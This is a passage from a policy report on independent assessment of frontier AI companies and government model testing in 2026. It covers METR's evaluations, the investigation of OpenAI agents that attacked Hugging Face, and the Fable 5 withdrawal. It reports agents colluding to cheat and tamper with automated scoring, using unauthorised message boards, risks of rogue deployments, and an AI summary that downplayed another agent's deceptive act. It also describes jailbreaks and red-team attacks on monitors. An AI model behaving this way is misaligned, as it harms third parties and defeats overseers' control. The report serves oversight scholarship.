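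According to METR, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusion because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

OpenAI had told METR about several internal incidents in which the model misbehaved. In its evaluation, published on 26 June, METR called it reassuring that OpenAI had caught them and cited the company's extensive monitoring of internal use. But OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and less than two weeks after the evaluation came out, they began the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't yet understand what was happening, so it could not have told METR. An assessor who relies on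 a company's account will miss whatever the company has missed, even if the account is honest. METR had warned in the same evaluation that testing before release can't show whether models are learning to evade the monitoring, because finding that out takes deep access to internal systems.

The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September was narrower. METR (2026) could query the model for ten business days, half the minimum in the EU's code of practice, and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR drafted the summary and approved the final text after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it. METR did not check whether Anthropic was complying with its own policies or test the model for any particular tendency to misbehave. Both evaluations fit AAL-1 because the assessors could draw some conclusions about one model and got much of their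 information about the company from the company itself.

### A pilot at four companies

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment that covered whole companies rather than single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including the raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with them on which non-public facts METR could publish. It then published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

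METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that would survive a serious effort to stop it. It expected such deployments to become much harder to stop within months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions.

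The four companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. This gave METR more independence than the usual terms, under which OpenAI's lawyers still had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that June.

Other terms, which METR disclosed, were weaker. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public facts, and METR mentioned these redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, to protect its relationships with them. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

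Companies' right to leave silently could bias the pilot. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the report would have looked just like one on a pilot that only four had joined. There is no evidence that any company left, but readers can't rule it out. Requiring METR to name every company that starts would remove the problem without revealing any secrets.

METR and its partners have also tested companies' safeguards. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR published a report on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They also found new vulnerabilities. These exercises come closer to AAL-2 in one respect,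 because the assessors tried the safeguards themselves instead of reading the company's description.

### Disagreements over Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes reports on how much risk its models pose, and METR has reviewed several of them. For the first review, in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR had access to the unredacted text and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

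METR's next review was much more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

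METR wrote that, with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and the corrections might have hidden the problems METR had found. METR therefore published two reviews, one of the original and one of the expected revision, and recommended that people read the first.

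In November, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR could compare Anthropic's public report with a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that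 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement may have been literally true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. At double the earlier pace, a company makes about six months' worth of the old progress in three months. Nobody could have discovered these omissions by reading the public report more carefully. The case is good evidence that access to private documents helps, though the correction took until November.

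### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior, and the team published its report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only outside investigation of the incident.

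Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. Platformer reports that the visits took place in July and August and led to a 91-page report. The three had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, and METR took no payment. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, with the raw chains of thought, and could talk to staff.

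The investigators could not query the main model involved, which was unreleased. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident (OpenAI, 2026), and its own researchers couldn't use it either. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7–13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Apart from the removals noted in the text, it removed nothing important to the conclusions, according to the opening statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

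The team concluded that the attack grew out of the agents' joint efforts to cheat on their test. The most common reason agents gave for joining in was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick or tamper with it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. These findings are useful, but the agreement ruled out any question about OpenAI itself, such as whether its safeguards had worked, how far the damage had spread, or whether its own inquiry and planned remedies were adequate.

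Three people couldn't closely read that many transcripts in six days, so the team relied heavily on AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had evaluated that model in June, and it accounted for about 5% of the activity in the incident. At least one AI summary was substantially misleading about an agent's malicious act because it didn't make clear that the act was deceptive. The team caught that error, but it shows a weakness in the method, since an AI system that judges its own kind leniently could mislead an assessor unintentionally.

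METR had published its own standard for such investigations on 28 July. The table compares the access METR wanted for a thorough investigation, as The Decoder summarises it, with the access OpenAI allowed.

| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What the team had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No use of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
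| Interviews with staff | Conversations with staff |
| Searches of the training data, to see how often similar behaviour had occurred | Not covered by the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

#### The defence and the critics

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) briefly defends the investigation, thanking OpenAI for the transcripts and the conversations with staff and writing that they set "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". METR had written in July that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner than a full one. No law required OpenAI to let outside investigators in, and without the visit the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

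Citing The New York Times, a letter to OpenAI published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) on 9 September accuses the company of dictating the audit's terms by restricting the data to a single week and limiting other access. It also refers to later research suggesting that the agents' operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams object to the legal position more than to the investigators. As far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. Such a body could have asked why the company took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, a question the agreement excluded.

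The critics and the investigators largely agree on the facts. Greenblatt himself points out that the unauthorised message boards dated from May and that the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July, both outside the team's scope. The team did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not confirm any of its claims. The critics are right that the exercise was not an audit of OpenAI, and the investigators didn't present it as one. However, readers who hear of an "independent investigation" may assume that somebody checked the company's conduct.

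The investigation is hard to place on the assurance scale. The transcripts gave the team more direct evidence than a typical AAL-1 evaluation provides, but OpenAI chose the period and topics, and an auditor at any level should be free to widen both.

### METR at Anthropic in the autumn

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR published its first large report from inside the company on 5 November. But METR did most of the work for that report before the announcement and had less access than an employee, so the report isn't a fair test of the new arrangement.

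From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, but METR still got more access than it had expected.

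The test scores of unreleased models were especially valuable. METR could date each model by when most of Anthropic's staff got access to it, so it could see progress that doesn't appear in public launches.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing over the next year.

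#### What readers can check

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR chose its methods and wrote its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

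On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

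A sceptic with only the public evidence could therefore reasonably believe that the pace has risen by much less than a factor of two. METR's confidence in a figure near two rests partly on evidence nobody else can see. METR wrote that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove details that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. The reason is plausible, since a report on how a company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same. But outsiders can't check it, and the company alone decides what to redact. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and sometimes a regulator, so that the secrets stay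 safe but the company isn't the only judge of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report, and urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

Even so, the report changed the views of some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra, who did not describe herself as part of the team, concluded from reading the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. A government that watched only public releases might have noticed the speed-up much later.

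The assessment met two of the three conditions of AAL-2, since METR saw a lot of non-public information and studied the company rather than one model. It only partly met the third, which was to rely less on the company's statements. METR could question staff and cross-check figures, but the figures came from Anthropic. If Anthropic had withheld an inconvenient dataset, METR might never have known it existed.

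### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI calls the agreements the first phase of its embedded evaluations. The initial work covers models during training and internal use, a period that pre-release testing misses.

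The terms in Mowshowitz's account differ a good deal between assessors. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first part, Apollo will have access to selected models and copies saved during training, the relevant training data, monitoring records and researchers.

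Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for the reports' conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction limits the reader's ability to judge.

Under a stricter rule for conversations, Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning, and there is no written record. OpenAI can decline to attest, and Apollo can then report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, but it also lets the company block testimony that is sometimes the only evidence of a management failure.

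METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's role is the hardest to describe as oversight. Its researchers will analyse the internal workings of models and report mainly to OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The public can't treat the work as an independent check, though it may well make models safer.

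#### Do the agreements keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. In its November announcement, OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its White House Accord commitments and did not mention the pledge. It offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

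Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord, which requires an external auditor by 31 December. But he concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge and worries that OpenAI is quietly withdrawing from it. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI has a partial defense of the limited access, because it called the agreements a first phase, which might lead to wider access, and because few employees at any laboratory can see everything. For example, OpenAI had closed the main model in the Hugging Face investigation to its own researchers. An assessor with "employee-level" access might therefore still not see what mattered most.

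Mowshowitz is right, though, on the published terms. A researcher at OpenAI can follow a suspicion from one project to another, while METR's first assessment covers one training run and Apollo's lasts four months. But the four agreements might produce more useful findings than a broad but vague right of access, because they name the claims and data to examine. It's too early to know, because Apollo's work should continue until about March 2027.

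### Dependence on goodwill

Every assessment inside a company so far has depended on that company's consent. Anthropic could refuse requests, the four companies in the pilot could leave, and OpenAI chose the week that investigators could examine. A company can also punish an assessor for an unwelcome report by not inviting them back, which breaks no agreement.

METR's account of the pilot shows that this affects assessors who are trying to be honest. METR was reluctant to publish certain unflattering claims because it wanted to keep its working relationships. That may have been sensible, because an assessor who loses access can't find anything. But readers can't measure how much they missed because of this restraint, and can infer only that METR's public criticisms are probably not the harshest it could have made.

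The goodwill can also benefit the public. OpenAI let the investigators return when their data proved inadequate, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish a review that contradicted the impression given by Anthropic's own report, though both companies faced some embarrassment as a result. No case yet shows what happens when an assessor's finding would delay a product or halt a training run, which is when the company's consent would matter most.

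### Who pays, and with what

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, so it avoids the problem of Gujarat's old system, in which factories paid their auditors. It depends on donors, and in August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR does accept free access to the companies' models, including free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The Hugging Face investigation alone used tokens worth roughly $400,000 at OpenAI's expense. If a company stopped supplying tokens, METR's other work would become more expensive, but this gives the company less influence over METR than a contract that paid its salaries would.

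Donations may not be enough if audits become routine. Assessors would then have to raise much more money from philanthropists, charge the companies, or draw on public funds or a levy. Raising more from philanthropists would leave public safety dependent on private generosity, and charging the companies would create the conflict of interest that METR has avoided.

### Too few assessors

The November assessment at Anthropic took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, to study essentially one question. Repeating it every quarter at all six signatories of the White House accord would take about 660 person-weeks a year, or roughly 14 people working full-time. That is affordable, but it would cover only the speed of AI research. Biological weapons, cyberattacks, model-weight security and management quality would each need their own specialists.

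A few organisations currently carry out most of these assessments. METR has assessed Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated the incident at OpenAI and become an embedded evaluator at both companies. This gives it experience that no other organisation has. But if METR shares a blind spot with the companies or makes a mistake in its methods, there may be no second team to notice. Its staff also know confidential information about competing companies, which may make those companies more cautious about what they show METR.

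### When the assessor is the security risk

Two attacks on METR partly support the companies' fear of leaks. In one, attackers stole an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used METR's credits for three weeks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, the credits would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had supplied them free. In a separate attack in May, intruders probed METR's public infrastructure. METR disclosed both incidents on 31 August and found no evidence that anyone had reached sensitive information.

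The stolen key gave access only to public models, so the damage was mostly financial. The same lapse could be far more serious if the credentials gave access to a company's unreleased models or research records. METR's failure to notice for three weeks is a good reason to limit what any single account can reach and to monitor how assessors use it, but not to exclude assessors. OpenAI also took at least a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

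## Case reports of governments testing and withholding models

The government institutes that test AI models depend on the companies' consent, much as METR does, and the institutes with the best record of finding faults have no power to stop a release. In June 2026, however, another part of the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from all their users within hours. The officials responsible have not published their evidence.

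### What the institutes get to see

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models under voluntary agreements. The American centre signed its first agreements in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic promised it access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI later said it had also given AISI material unavailable to customers, including versions of a model without the usual refusals, prototypes of its safeguards, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor for misuse.

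Much of this work takes place in the last weeks before a launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff prepared for the launch of Claude Fable 5 by spending thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards.

Neither institute can delay a release. They send their findings to the developer, which decides whether to wait. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure every two hours or slightly longer, on average.

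### Tests that led to a fix

Some government tests have made products safer. In 2025, the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers had thought an attacker couldn't exploit the flaws, but the centre's staff combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The same year, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a way past them that its usual detection had missed.

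A case from April 2026 was less satisfactory. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and judged it the most capable model on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release the model to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. In six hours, AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests.

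OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the fix worked. If six hours were enough to break the safeguards the first time, checking the final version would have taken little time.

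Most of what the public knows about these fixes comes from the developers, who have little reason to publicise a warning they ignored. The cases show that government testers can find serious faults, but not how often companies act on the findings.

### The June order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

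One task was to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The other task was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

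The 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, who may have it for some time before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before the model's release. The order is also narrow, and would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

The order gives the main roles to the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency, and only a consulting role to the institute that houses CAISSI. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISSI should lead the evaluations instead. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it was reportedly using an earlier Mythos model, so it may have its own interest in how widely others can use such systems.

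### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order relied on export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known American use of these powers for such a purpose. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off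 both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

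If Anthropic's account is complete, the government withdrew a model over something customers could already do with older models. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account, and officials may have had other evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government has not published the order. Anthropic said at the time that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given their evidence only verbally.

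Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming. CAISSI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own specialists had a high opinion of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

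The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for the testers' research. The company had cooperated with such tests for nearly two years, so it might have offered this anyway, but the order gave it another reason to.

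Export control was also poorly suited to the danger, because it restricts access by nationality and users of any nationality can do harm with a model. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while the company's foreign safety researchers lost access.

### OpenAI's limited release

As OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one for science and technology policy, asked it to let only a small group of approved partners use the model at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

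OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It added that this sort of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. Sam Altman introduced the arrangement with the words "Bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

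By that date, OpenAI's agents had begun their attack on Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved. The government's request controlled which customers could use GPT-5.6 but did not restrict what OpenAI did with its models in-house.

### The framework nobody outside may read

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under freedom-of-information law and then sued for it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

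The government produced 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners, the framework's legal authority, and the terms on which companies could join a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

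On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists among them a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions that protect classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

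Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a company could train a model to score just below a known threshold and a foreign government could learn from the tests what the NSA worries about. Publishing the length of a review or a company's right to challenge a decision seems unlikely to help an attacker.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because AISI can't test an American model before release if the developer isn't allowed to share it.

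### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner, who works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created a licence, but together the steps let the administration set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. The framework is formally voluntary, but every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to its limited release two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

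Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same, but he objects to one person holding this power in secret. A president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delay a company's model while a competitor launched its own. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the administration had been fighting Anthropic in court since earlier in the year over the Defense Department's decision to call the company a "supply chain risk", so suspicion of its motives was predictable.

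The arrangement has critics on both sides of American politics. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, argued as soon as Trump signed the order that it really set up mandatory approval of models. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein made a related criticism in Lawfare. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he sees great power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

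The administration maintains that it has created no licence. A clause in the June order rules out reading it as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security adds that the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority. But export controls already have that authority, so the administration could use them to compel a company without relying on the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also weakened the official position when he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

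Conner's description fits the two June episodes well. The government held back one model and removed another, and both companies waited for its consent before offering them widely. But two episodes in one month don't make a permanent system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. The arrangement also lacks the published criteria, decision deadline and route of appeal that a proper licence would have. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

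### Who directs the American testers?

In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in directing CAISSI, and that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. An earlier Reuters story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), supports their account. It relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

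Kratsios and Cairncross run the two White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Cairncross's office also refused to release the framework. If the reports are right, the people who test the models answer to the people who decide whether to withhold the models and what the public may learn about the rules.

Critics who spoke to the AP fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, both of which it needs. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now also runs the centre.

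Nobody has shown that an official changed a test result. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Congress began asking why in August. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. A White House official mentioned poor coordination between agencies to The Information, and moving the staff may simply have been a response to that. But publishing results makes it much easier for an agency to defend itself against a charge of political interference.

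### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The EU's AI Office can examine a model without the company's permission, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The office began by sending developers of general-purpose models a "Simple request for information" on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with model testing.

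In October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests followed the break-in at Hugging Face and similar intrusions by an Anthropic model. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

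The office was also slow to learn of the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post, as the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*. Benifei wanted the office to use its powers more actively.

News coverage up to late November describes information requests but no evaluation of a model, formal proceeding, order or fine. The Commission may have started an evaluation or proceeding without announcing it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that campaign groups were urging European leaders to support full enforcement. Four months is a short time to build a case that could survive in court, so this record is weak evidence that the Commission lacks the will to act.

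Staffing may be a more lasting problem. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one for each company that received a request. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it would compete with everyone else for the same few specialists.

### How the cases compare

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | White House and Commerce Department | EU AI Office |
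|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal power** | None over releases | None over releases | Export controls, plus informal requests | Can demand information and access; the Commission can restrict models and impose fines |
| **Technical skill** | Strong; broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours | Good past results, but little money and no permanent head | Hard to judge, because the evidence and the NSA's tests are secret | 36 evaluators in July; no published evaluation yet |
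| **Speed** | Tests before launch, but may miss the final version | Tests before launch | Withdrew a model three days after its release | Sent first requests after three weeks |
| **Openness** | Publishes some results | Has stopped publishing | Has published neither the export order nor the framework | Announces some requests, but not the companies' answers |
| **Independence** | Part of the government; needs companies' consent | Reportedly answers to White House officials | Run by political appointees | Part of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry |

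None of the four combines strong legal power with a public record of skilled testing. The closest thing to a remedy would be for the EU to hire people with AISI's experience, or for Britain to give AISI a legal right to test the final version of a model.

The Fable 5 case shows that the US government can remove a leading model within hours without a new law. Nobody can tell whether the removal prevented any harm, because that depends on what attackers would have done with the model in those weeks. Quick action may not require secrecy, since the FRONTIER Act would combine emergency orders with a later hearing.

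The known cases are also probably not typical. The public noticed when Fable 5 disappeared, and OpenAI chose to announce the government's request. But the public might never learn of a private phone call that persuaded a company to delay a launch by two weeks, or of a government tester's warning that a company ignored.

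## Case reports from data-protection and competition authorities

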